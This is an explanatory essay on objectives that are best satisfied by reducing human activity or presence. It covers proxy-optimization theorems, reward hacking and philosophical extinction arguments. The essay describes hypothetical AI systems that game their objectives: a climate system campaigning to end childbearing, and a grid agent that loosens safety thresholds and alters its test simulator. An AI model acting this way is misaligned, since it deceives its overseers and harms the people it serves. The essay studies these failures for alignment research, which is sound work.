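# Objectives Best Satisfied by Reducing Human Activity or Presence

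## What it means for an objective to be best met by people doing less

Some goals given to AI systems and institutions are best met when people do less or when fewer people are present. Typical examples are fewer injuries, lower emissions, lower cost and less harm. A city can reduce road injuries by making its streets safer, but also by discouraging people from going out. AI safety researchers often discuss the problem through thought experiments that end in human extinction. It can also arise in much smaller settings, wherever people measure the total amount of a harm but not the activity that goes with it.

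### Objectives, proxies and optima

An objective, or reward, is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximize or minimize. The idea also applies well outside AI. In the New York Times, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) gave the examples of autopilots that minimize deviations from level flight, retailers that choose store locations to maximize shareholder return, and governments that make policy to speed up GDP growth.

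In what Russell calls the standard model, people supply a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) describes two technical versions. A problem-solving program receives a cost function and a goal, then searches for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, receives a reward function and learns a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The optimum is the state or course of action that scores best. It depends on the objective and on the actions available to the system, and in simple cases people can work it out on paper before building anything.

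Designers can seldom measure what they actually want, so they use a measurable proxy, such as viewing time. According to Quanta Magazine, YouTube used recommendation algorithms to maximize viewing time, and computer scientists and users began to notice that the algorithm seemed to do this by recommending ever more extreme and conspiratorial videos. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want. It does not require trickery. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) gives the example of an AI whose training rewards the number of smiling humans. Filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling humans would satisfy that specification even better than cheering people up.

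### Three factors in every total

Viewing time and smiles are things the designers wanted more of. Injuries, emissions and costs are things they want less of, and a total of that kind factors into three parts:

total burden = people × activity per person × burden per unit of activity

The burden is whatever the objective counts, such as injuries or tonnes of carbon dioxide. It equals the number of people times the activity per person times the burden per unit of activity. The first two factors multiply to give the exposure, the amount of activity during which a harm could occur. The equation is true by definition, because the burden per unit of activity is the total divided by the exposure, so it doesn't show what causes the burden. Halving any one factor while the others stay fixed halves the total, so an objective based only on the total is met equally well by halving the number of people,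 the activity per person, or the burden per unit of activity.

Take a town of 100,000 residents who each make 10 trips a week, with one injury per million trips. That comes to a million trips and, on average, one injury a week. The town can halve the injuries in three ways:

| Change | Residents | Trips per resident per week | Injuries per million trips | Injuries per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
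| None | 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Safer trips | 100,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fewer trips | 100,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fewer residents | 50,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the objective is the fewest injuries per week, the last three rows tie, but the towns they describe are very different for residents. In one, people travel as much as before, but more safely. In another, people make 500,000 fewer trips a week to jobs, shops and friends. In the last, half the residents are gone.

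When making trips safer and reducing the number of trips score equally well, cost and speed decide between them, and making trips safer can be slower and more expensive. In an interview with Carnegie Council (2020), Russell attributed the fall in road deaths per mile to better brakes and steering, better driver training, collision-warning systems, and laws on speed and turn signals. These accumulated over decades, whereas closing a footpath takes a morning. Engineers can also rarely reduce the risk per trip all the way to zero, but the number of trips or residents can reach exactly zero, so the only sure way to get a perfect score is to empty the street.

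If the objective is to reduce injuries per trip instead of total injuries, everyone travelling half as much no longer helps, but keeping the people at higher risk at home still does. Suppose that frail residents make 100,000 of the million weekly trips and suffer 0.55 injuries a week on average, while everyone else makes 900,000 trips and suffers 0.45. If the frail residents stop going out, the rate falls from 1 injury per million trips to 0.5, the same drop that making every trip twice as safe would produce.

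### The definition

An objective belongs to this class when moving towards its optimum reduces human presence, activity or options below what the people concerned want, and the objective does not measure that loss. Presence is the number of people in a setting, activity is what they do, and options are what they could do if they chose. Options are listed separately because a resident who never crosses a bridge at night still loses something when the town locks it.

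People sometimes say that such an objective quietly rewards human absence, meaning that it does so without registering the loss. In the town, the half-million missing trips appear in the weekly figures only as half an injury saved. No system needs to hide the loss, because the objective doesn't count it. If the town instead subtracted points for every trip residents lost against their wishes, the penalty might be too small and the optimum might still be bad, but residents would have a number to dispute. The objective would then be badly weighted, which is a different fault from omitting the loss.

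Requests between people leave out just as much, usually without harm. In a podcast interview, Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell gives the example of asking a taxi driver to go to the airport. If reaching the airport were the complete objective, the driver would be free to do 180 miles an hour and run over pedestrians on the way. The passenger doesn't need to rule this out, because the driver already knows not to do it. Russell argues that a machine with a fixed objective lacks that shared background and acts as if its designers did not care about whatever they forgot to include. A theorem supports a version of this claim under certain conditions, and people dispute whether the claim still applies to systems that learn from human writing.

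### Russell's carbon dioxide example

Russell has used one example of such an objective several times. In the short version, which appears in the New York Times essay, a superintelligent climate control system must restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial concentrations, and Russell asks what happens if its solution is a human population of zero.

Russell gives the longer form in another podcast interview, Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. He says the carbon dioxide goal is perfectly reasonable to state to another human being, since that person shares the rest of our preferences about the future. As a sole objective, though, it has many solutions, and the simplest is "let's get rid of the humans," because the carbon dioxide comes from people's economic activity.

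The designers then add a rule that the system must restore carbon dioxide levels without killing anyone. The system next plans a decades-long social media campaign to convince people that having children is immoral. People stop having children, the human race goes extinct, and the system has met its objective without breaking the rule. Wells, in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?*, reports the same two steps from a BBC Radio 4 interview.

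Both plans reduce the number of people. The rule against killing removes one way of doing that but doesn't change the reward for it. Russell expects this pattern to repeat. In his view, designers can forbid a scenario once somebody has described it, but a different one will then happen.

This thought experiment is evidence about what the objective rewards, not about what any system has done. It is also incomplete, because carbon dioxide stays in the air long after emissions stop. A world without people would still take a very long time to return to preindustrial levels, so a system that had to finish sooner would also need to remove the gas. The argument still works because, with everything else equal, the objective favours an empty world over a populated one that emits.

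### Cases that look similar

An objective best met by people doing less is easy to confuse with one best met by a machine doing less. Dorsa Sadigh, an AI scientist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that she often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stalled in front of something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. The car was avoiding contact with a moving object, as programmed. It met that objective by staying still, and Sadigh's delay contributed nothing. Designers of cautious systems also have to deal with machines that do too little. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong, 2017) proposes AI systems that change the world very little, and then has to find ways to keep their impact high enough to be useful.

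Many extinction scenarios fall outside the class too. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recounts Marvin Minsky's scenario of an AI that turns the entire Earth into computing resources to prove a mathematical conjecture. Nick Bostrom imagined a robot that turns the world into a paper clip factory. People are harmed in these scenarios because they occupy useful material or might get in the way. According to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), avoiding whatever would stop the task is a natural subgoal for almost any task. *Extinction Risks from AI* adds that wiping out humanity might be the most efficient way to prevent opposition.

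The test for telling the two kinds of objective apart is whether people doing less would still help if nobody could interfere with the system and it had all the material it needed. Less human activity would still lower an injury count or an emissions total, but it would not help with the proof or the paper clips.

Two of Russell's other scenarios, which the journalist Danny Fortson quotes, fall outside this class of objectives, as the paper clip example does. In one, an AI told to cure cancer induces tumours in every living person because that is the fastest way to run its drug trials. In the other, a machine reverses the acidification of the oceans and uses up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen in the process. The victims are test subjects in the first scenario and bystanders in the second, and their absence would not improve the AI's score in either. The wording of the goal matters, though.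 Unlike "Find a cure for cancer", "Minimize the number of people with cancer" belongs to the class, because that number is zero when there are no people.

Restrictions that people endorse fall outside the definition for another reason. A speed limit reduces injuries but removes the option of driving faster. Where drivers accept the limit as a fair exchange for safer roads, their options have not fallen below what they want. The limit is excluded only because they accept it. A limit of five miles an hour on every road would cut injuries further, but most people would call it a loss. It also matters whom one asks. Russell told Carnegie Council that people first responded to the car by having someone walk in front of it with a flag, and that this was to some extent right, given the horrifying death rates. Motorists and pedestrians could reasonably have disagreed about the flag, and the definition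 provides no way to combine their wishes.

### A borderline case

Suppose residents of the same town of 100,000 use a travel app whose objective is to reduce injuries. The app shows them the risk before each trip. Residents cut back from 10 trips a week to 8, and injuries fall from 1 a week to 0.8. This counts as an improvement because the objective measures injuries and ignores the number of trips. What the residents want is hard to determine, because the app has influenced it.

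If residents had been underestimating the danger and the app's figures are accurate, eight trips is what they want now that they know more, and they have lost nothing. If the app exaggerates the danger, they are going out less than they would if they knew the real risk. A survey would not distinguish these cases, because in both cases residents might well say that eight trips is plenty. In *If We Succeed*, Russell raises the general problem that a machine may gradually change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, and that it is unclear whether the machine should serve people as they are now or as they will be later.

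Quanta Magazine reports that one partial answer from Russell is to look at meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable. On that reading, the definition should compare activity with what people want, or would come to want through changes of mind they would accept. This would include changes of mind caused by accurate warnings but not those caused by scare stories. It's unclear whether it would include changes caused by an app that truthfully reports every accident but never mentions that walking is good for the heart.

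The app's objective is easier to classify than its first result. Suppose accurate warnings reduce trips to 8 a week, with 0.8 injuries, and exaggerated warnings reduce them to 5, with 0.5 injuries. Exaggerating scores better, so the objective belongs to the class even if the town has so far seen only accurate warnings. The campaign against having children in Russell's example is similar. By the end of it, people may sincerely want no children, but the system created that wish, which improves its score.

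## Why whatever an objective leaves out can be driven to its minimum

An objective that leaves out human activity can still favor reducing it, because activity usually takes up space, time, money or something else that a system may be able to use to raise its score. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled this problem mathematically and proved two theorems about its effects.

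### The model and Theorem 1

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. People's true utility U is a continuous function of these numbers that rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

A state is feasible only if a continuous constraint function C, which rises with every attribute, is zero or less. Once C reaches zero, one attribute can increase only if another decreases. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

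The designer gives an AI system a proxy that includes fewer than L of the attributes and rises when any included attribute rises. The system then changes the world step by step, through feasible states only, until the proxy score approaches the highest feasible level. The model makes no other assumptions about how the system does this, so the results apply to any optimization method that succeeds.

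If this process settles into a state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower bound in that state (Theorem 1).

To prove this, suppose the system has settled in a state where some omitted attribute is still above its lower bound. Lowering that attribute slightly doesn't change the proxy score, because the proxy omits it, but it reduces C, which frees some of the budget. The system can then use the freed budget to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. Because C is continuous, a small enough rise keeps the state feasible, and the proxy score goes up. The original state therefore wasn't the best-scoring one, so the system can't have settled there.

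Nothing in the proof requires the system to prefer less of the omitted attribute. It only has to prefer more of something else.

### A two-attribute case

Let x be human activity and p be output, with x² + p² ≤ 100 and neither allowed to be negative. People value both equally, so the true value of a state is x + p. The best feasible state has x and p both at 7.07, for a total value of 14.1. Suppose a system starts from that state with a proxy that counts only p.

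| Output p | Activity x | True value x + p |
|---|---|---|
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 6 | 14.0 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.4 |
| 9.9 | 1.41 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

The system ends at p = 10 and x = 0, worth 10. The early steps remove only slightly more activity than they add in output, since going from 7.07 to 8 adds 0.93 of output and removes 1.07 of activity. The last 0.1 of output removes 1.41 of activity, about 14 times what it adds, but that step still increases the proxy.

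The starting point also matters. If the same system starts at x = 2 and p = 2, a state worth 4, it still ends in the state worth 10. People are then better off by their own measure, even though all activity has stopped.

### How bad it gets

Theorem 1 shows where the omitted attributes end up, and Theorem 2 addresses how much people lose, under a joint condition on U and C. For every utility level u, the states that satisfy the budget and have utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, moving the world ever further in one direction must eventually make it either infeasible or worse than u.

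When this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually lowers utility to any given level. When the condition fails, this outcome is not guaranteed for at least one incomplete proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, a form of diminishing returns is enough to satisfy the condition. The utility each attribute adds per unit of budget must keep falling as the attribute grows, and must tend to zero.

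The proviso about falling far enough is a problem for human activity, because people can't make fewer than zero trips. In the two-attribute case, this limit caps the loss at 4.1. The loss would be much larger if people valued activity and output only in combination. If the true value were x × p, the same move would reduce it from 50 to 0.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, raises the same objection in general form. In one example, people value happiness h and beauty b, neither of which can be negative, the budget is 2ʰ + 2ᵇ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. The optimization starts with 2 of each and ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Although the condition of Theorem 2 holds, total value rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero. Neth also considers the condition too strict, because it excludes every utility function that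 has a limit to how bad things can get. Proxies can clearly do harm under those functions too.

Neth's replacement, called Actual Balance, is easier to check. It requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current one. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started, but not how soon. In the two-attribute case, Actual Balance holds if the starting state is the best one, because no state without activity is worth more than 10, but it fails if the starting state is x = 2 and p = 2.

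Actual Balance seems safe to assume for the activity of a whole town, since hardly anyone would give up every trip in exchange for more output. But it can fail for a single place. A town may well be better off if nobody walks across a particular railway line, as long as there is a bridge nearby. So whether zero activity counts as a loss depends partly on the size of the area.

### When activity competes with the score

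The proof of Theorem 1 works only if lowering activity frees a resource that can increase the proxy. For example, suppose a traffic signal has 60 seconds of green time per cycle to divide between vehicles and pedestrians, and its controller maximizes vehicles per hour. Each second of crossing time reduces the number of vehicles that get through, so the optimal plan gives pedestrians no time unless a rule sets a minimum.

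Human activity continues where the objective depends on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue (from watch time or clicks), engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four must sum to no more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. True utility is the sum of the four attributes. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because measuring diversity takes substantial resources and measuring well-being is extremely hard.

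With lower bounds of zero, the best split is 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes the sum of revenue and engagement quality ends with 7.07 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. Viewing remains because watch time is part of the score, and if anything, the system has a reason to increase it. But the hours in a day are also scarce, so extra viewing may come out of sleep or time with friends, which the proxy omits.

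Human work can have the same protection. If output can't exceed the hours that people work, the constraint is p ≤ x, and cutting x lowers the maximum output instead of raising it. This breaks the model's assumption that every attribute uses up the budget. But the protection lasts only until something can replace the workers. Once a machine can produce the same output, the people on the factory floor take up space that another machine could use.

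Some human activity doesn't affect the score. A factory's scheduling system, for example, gains nothing if a park across town is empty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that proxies don't all become harmful, and that stronger optimization doesn't always reduce what people actually want. The effect depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment. Minimizing an injury count can conflict with travel even when the two don't share a budget, because each trip adds some risk.

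### Proxies that include everything but weigh it badly

Neth also criticizes the model because leaving attributes out is only one way a proxy can go wrong. A proxy can also include every attribute in simplified form. If true utility is a weighted sum of two attributes and nobody knows the weights, designers might just add the two. Or they might use something that only correlates with what people value, and the correlation may vanish once a system starts to optimize for it.

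*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute that people care about. In one version of the model, training guarantees that an AI system's values rise with each of these attributes, but the system may trade them off differently than people do. The Pareto frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to a state worth η or less exactly when the frontier contains such a state.

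In the two-attribute case, the frontier is the quarter circle from (0, 10) to (10, 0), and its endpoints are worth 10. So a proxy can include both activity and output and still lead to no activity. One example is output plus one hundredth of the square of activity. At any fixed level of output, more activity raises this score, yet the highest-scoring feasible state has output p = 10 and activity x = 0. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent whose objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, but which can sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

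Less extreme errors can be fairly harmless. If the proxy gives activity half its true weight, the optimum has 4.5 of activity and 8.9 of output. The total value is 13.4, or 95 percent of the best possible, so a roughly correct weight here recovers most of what is lost by leaving activity out. If the proxy gives activity a tenth of its true weight, activity falls to 1 and the total to 10.9, which is hardly better than leaving activity out.

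Cross and colleagues also consider training that limits how often a system's values disagree with people's. When the number of states is finite and people regard none of them as perfect, misjudging one state is enough for a catastrophe. Their example is a railway junction with two trains and four possible switch settings. People rate three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which leads to a crash, at 0. A system that agrees on the first three but rates the fourth at 1 will cause the crash. When the states form a continuous range, a catastrophic proxy exists however strict the limit on disagreement. They prove this by adding a very narrow spike to people's values at the worst state.

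Similarly, a system used in a town might judge every ordinary day as residents would and misjudge only a day when nobody leaves home. Testers who sampled only ordinary days would never find the error.

These results prove that bad proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say their spiked proxy isn't particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. To estimate the danger, researchers would need to know how likely training is to produce each proxy, which the model doesn't specify.

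### How many bits a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information designers would have to supply to make an objective safe. They consider agents that know their environment well and pursue objectives that score only outcomes.

Their definition of catastrophe uses two benchmarks. The first is the best expected result from acting without any information about the environment or people's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network would fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best expected result from competently optimizing an objective unrelated to people's preferences. A superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two benchmarks.

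Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must contain about people's true preferences:

bits needed ≥ D / a

Here a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. It compares two coins. One lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with probability equal to the benchmark for an unrelated objective plus half its standard deviation. D typically grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The designers need a list of alternatives in case that outcome is out of reach, and dividing by a accounts for this.

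Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the other coin's probability is 0.001, and a is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Designers could easily supply that much. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an AI agent that maintains a company's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the designers might need millions or billions of alternatives. But D grows only with the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are, so it reaches terabytes only if they are almost unimaginably rare.

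The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad teaches the agent nothing about any other. The second is that what is attainable is independent of what people prefer. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is a limitation. They extend the theorem to clusters of similar outcomes, where an agent generalizes perfectly within a cluster and not at all between clusters. They argue that the bound can remain enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, so grouping them doesn't reduce the number of alternatives much.

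Neither assumption fits human activity very well. Someone who learns that one deserted town is bad has learned something about nearly all deserted towns, however much they differ in other ways. A designer can say in one sentence that residents should still be able to make the trips they want. The attainable outcomes also reflect what people want, since people built streets in order to use them. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think this omission would be hard to fix once someone noticed it.

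Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch an objective against a failure they have identified. They imagine an agent that runs an energy grid and scores well by having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid both changes, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

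A proxy that covers two attributes has the same weakness. Add a third attribute z, residents' choice of where to go, and let x² + p² + z² ≤ 100. The best state has 5.77 of each attribute, for a total value of 17.3. If the designers notice that the proxy omits activity and change it from p to p + x, the system ends with 7.07 of output, 7.07 of activity and no choice, for a total value of 14.1.

### Stopping before the optimum

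Another way to limit the damage is to optimize less. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) examined when optimizing a proxy could make behaviour worse, but left open whether limited optimization would make such proxies safe. Marklund and colleagues provide a partial answer, which they call Goldilocks' Law. No matter how little information designers can convey, some proxy within that limit does better than acting without information, if the agent optimizes it gently enough.

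Their model rewards the agent for a higher proxy score and penalizes it for departing from a set of uninformed starting policies. The result requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that certain starting policies are truly better than others. It proves that a suitable proxy and level of optimization exist, but doesn't give designers a way to find them.

The two-attribute case shows why stopping early can work. The system starts at x = 6 and p = 6, for a total of 12. The budget has some slack, so the system can raise output to 8 without reducing activity, which brings the total to 14. After that, it can raise output only by cutting activity, and if it continues to the end, the total falls to 10. Stopping at 8 would have been better for everyone, but the proxy score rises throughout, from 6 to 10, so it can't be used to tell when to stop.

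Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse overall. This requires people to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not its exact level. Even that can be hard to judge, because harm may appear late or have other causes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, under further assumptions, people can avoid the loss by updating the proxy as the world changes. Both approaches depend on someone noticing that activity has begun to fall, which they can't tell from the output figures alone.

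## Objectives that count only harms

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, omitted attributes fall to their minimum because they compete with the scored attributes for a resource. An objective that counts only harms can have the same effect without this competition, because every person is a possible source of harm and nothing a person enjoys or achieves can add to the score.

Suppose a system's score is zero minus the sum of all harms, and no harm can be negative. The highest possible score is then zero. A world without people scores zero because it has nobody to harm. A populated world scores lower if even one person suffers a harm that the objective counts, such as a pricked finger. If 100,000 people each suffer 1 unit of harm a year and enjoy 50 units of good, the year's score is −100,000 because the objective ignores the good.

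Emptying a populated world may itself cause harm, but only once, while ordinary life causes some every year. If the transition causes 3 million units of harm and ordinary life causes 100,000 a year, emptying the world leads to less total harm after 30 years. A system that discounts later harms steeply might never count emptying the world as less harmful.

### The world-destruction argument

Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s. Karl Popper had proposed, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, that people should stop demanding the greatest happiness for the greatest number and demand "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), named the principle and replied with the case of a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race. Knutsson (2019) traces the argument back a little further, to the Swedish philosopher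 Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own theory. Step by step, it runs:

1. An act is right if and only if it leads to no more suffering than any alternative.
2. A ruler can kill everyone instantly and painlessly.
3. If people live on, some of them will suffer before they die.
4. Killing everyone therefore leads to the least suffering, and the ruler ought to do it.
5. Killing everyone would be wicked.
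6. The theory is therefore false.

Smart thought the theory could permit painful killings too, since the toothache and illness a person would otherwise suffer usually far outweigh the pain of a brief stabbing. He didn't think the theory could avoid this conclusion by counting grief, because mourners who accepted the theory ought to be glad that the dead person will suffer no more.

Steps 5 and 6 give people a reason to reject the theory. They offer no protection against a machine built to minimize suffering, because its objective has no term for wickedness. Smart conceded one advantage of Popper's principle, that people agree more readily on evils than on goods. This is probably also why safety targets count injuries but not enjoyment.

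### Popper's answer and the appeal to rights

Popper supposed that R. N. Smart's conclusion would follow if minimizing suffering were the criterion of right action. According to Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Popper replied that he had never meant minimizing suffering as that criterion, only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, agreed in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that charitable readers should not take Popper for a negative utilitarian in R. N. Smart's sense.

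R. N. Smart had anticipated part of this answer. He thought the rules about tolerance and tyranny were justified by their consequences. Tyranny leads to misery in the long run, but no one would be left to suffer after the weapon was used. If the rules are instead independent of their consequences, they conflict with minimizing suffering, and he thought anyone who took minimizing suffering seriously would override them.

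Popper's answer works well for a minister who cares about many things and uses the rule to choose between two hospital budgets, but it doesn't help with a system whose only objective is to follow the rule.

Another reply is that no reduction in suffering can justify violating rights. The philosopher David Benatar holds a view of this kind. According to Crooked Timber's *Better Never to Have Been* (2008), he thinks people have a powerful moral reason to bring about human extinction, but only by permissible means such as not having children, and not by murder or forced abortion.

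A constraint against killing would stop the ruler from using the weapon, but the objective would still be best satisfied by a world without people. When the designers of Russell's climate system forbade it to kill, it campaigned against having children instead. To stop this, the constraint would also have to cover persuasion, and probably making parenthood too expensive.

### Preferences and people who never exist

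Some replies change what counts as a harm. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering Focused Ethics* (2023) includes the view that death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, not because awareness stops. On this view, even a painless weapon harms nearly everyone in Smart's example, because they want to go on living.

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) built a theory on preferences alone, arguing that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his conclusion: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." On this view, someone with a thousand satisfied wishes and one frustrated wish makes the world worse by one frustration, because the satisfied wishes don't offset it. An empty world contains no frustrations,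 so the theory ranks no world above it. Killing people who want to live frustrates that wish, which gives the theory a reason against killing them. But if the score is a simple total, the frustrations that killing prevents in later generations can outweigh that reason.

Benatar reaches a similar conclusion about new people by another route. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), starts from four claims:

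- The presence of pain is bad.
- The presence of pleasure is good.
- The absence of pain is good, even if nobody enjoys that good.
- The absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it.

Benatar argues that never existing has an advantage over existing, because it involves no pain. He does not count the pleasure in a life as an offsetting advantage, because if the person had never existed, nobody would be deprived of it. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, however pleasant the life.

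Benatar defends the four claims by arguing that they explain common attitudes. Many people think they have a duty not to create miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones. They feel sad for suffering strangers far away but not for the happy people who could have existed on an uninhabited island. Thaddeus Metz offered a rival explanation of the judgment about duties, that starting a life is permissible if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar replied that this only restates the judgment, and that Metz didn't explain the reaction to the island.

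Benatar's four claims count lost pleasure as bad for anyone who already exists, so they are not a harms-only objective. They would count Smart's weapon as bad in this respect, because it would deprive billions of people of pleasures they would otherwise have had. Some critics have argued that Benatar is committed to ending the species by killing, but Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, finds Benatar's denial persuasive. The claims favor a population that shrinks because people who die are not replaced.

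Draper accepts all four claims but rejects the conclusion. In one example, Jane Doe's life would contain some pain and far more pleasure. Draper thinks her pleasure has value only if she exists at some time, so the standard for comparing her existing with her never existing depends on which one happens. Her life is better than never existing by the standard that applies if she exists, but worse by the standard that applies if she doesn't. Draper concludes that neither outcome is better and that they aren't equally good.

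A system that gives every outcome a single number can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Designers who agree with Draper would have to keep the system from making decisions about who gets born.

### Objectives that also count goods

Philosophers who use the world-destruction argument often prefer traditional utilitarianism, which adds up positive well-being and subtracts suffering. Knutsson argues that this theory has a similar problem. Under it, killing everybody would be right if the killer could replace them with beings who had slightly more well-being in total, even if the people killed lived in a paradise.

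Suppose the people now alive will have 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and their replacements would have 130 and 40. Under traditional utilitarianism, replacing everyone is right, because happiness minus suffering rises from 80 to 90. A negative utilitarian choosing between only these two futures would keep the present population, because replacement doubles the suffering.

Defenders of either theory can say that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. Knutsson lists considerations on both sides. Without people, wild animals that suffer would have more room and nobody to help them. An artificial intelligence that wiped out humanity might spread suffering far beyond Earth, though a surviving humanity might do that as well. These considerations matter only if all suffering everywhere counts. A town's injury total excludes wild animals and other planets, so this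 defense does not apply to it.

Another defense is that people usually get the best results by following firm rules against killing instead of calculating the consequences each time. Knutsson replies that killing everyone could still be the right act by the theory's own criterion, and that a president or dictator might do best by being prepared to do it. A machine that searches directly for the highest score doesn't follow rules against killing unless its designers build them in.

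Knutsson concludes only that the argument gives no reason to prefer traditional to negative utilitarianism. Part of his case relies on the judgment that killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to create happiness, and many readers may disagree. The replacement example doesn't depend on that judgment. If an objective also counts goods, an empty world is no longer automatically the best outcome, but the total is still the same whoever enjoys the goods.

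### Averages and fixed populations

Dividing the total harm by the number of people still rewards removing those who suffer more than average. Suppose that in the town of 100,000, 90,000 residents suffer 1 unit of harm a year each, and 10,000 who are chronically ill suffer 11 units each. The total is 200,000 units and the average is 2. If the ill residents move away or die, the average falls to 1, the same result as halving everyone's suffering. The average is undefined for an empty town, but a town with one unharmed resident gets a perfect score of zero.

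Averaging well-being instead of harm has the same flaw, because the average rises whenever someone below it disappears.

Designers could instead hold the population constant by listing the residents and giving the worst possible score if anyone is missing. Reducing the number of people then no longer improves the score, but reducing each person's activity still can. If the objective counts travel injuries, it reaches its optimum when all 100,000 residents are alive and at home.

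Counting loneliness and boredom as harms would add some harm to the score for staying at home, but the objective would still ignore the value of the things people go out to do. Ord points out that people often accept suffering for the sake of something good, as when they go to the gym or sprint for a bus to reach the theater on time. If every resident would willingly accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, a harms-only objective would score that choice at −5 and doing nothing at 0. It would therefore rule out a change that would make every resident better off.

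Ord also imagines a joyful world, free of suffering, that loses almost all its happiness, leaving its people with muzak and potatoes. Everyone is still there and nobody suffers, so a score that counts only harms is zero before and after.

Knutsson would dispute these examples, because he denies that positive well-being exists. He describes the high points of his own life mainly as relief. If he is right, people go to the theater to escape some discomfort or unmet wish, and a complete list of harms would include missing a performance. But practical objectives fall far short of a complete list. An injury count, for example, leaves out the unmet wish to see a play. Even with a complete list, a system could still do well by persuading people to stop wanting to go.

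### Putting a price on activity

The remaining fix is to count goods too, and Ord distinguishes several ways to weigh them. If happiness only breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering, avoiding a single pinprick justifies giving up any amount of happiness. If suffering beyond some threshold outweighs any amount of happiness, then in a series of pains that each differ only slightly from the next, one must be infinitely worse than the one before it. Setting an exchange rate between suffering and happiness avoids both problems, but Ord doubts that the two have a natural common unit.

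People can at least count trips and injuries. As before, the town averages a million trips and one injury a week, and frail residents account for 100,000 of the trips and 0.55 of the injuries. Suppose each trip adds 1 point to the system's score and each injury subtracts a fixed number of points.

| Points lost per injury | Frail residents' trips | Everyone else's trips |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 182,000 | Raise the score | Raise the score |
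| About 182,000 to 2 million | Lower the score | Raise the score |
| Over 2 million | Lower the score | Lower the score |

At 500,000 points per injury, the system scores best if the frail residents stay at home, because their trips contribute −175,000 points. The town's million trips are still worth 500,000 points overall, so the objective appears to reward going out.

A lower weight on injuries would let them out, but it would also make the system more tolerant of injuries everywhere. Since people agree less about goods than about evils, they are likely to argue about this weight more than any other part of the objective. If the objective instead used an activity floor, which forbids a system to push activity below a set level, people would argue about where to set that level.

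### Treating means as ends

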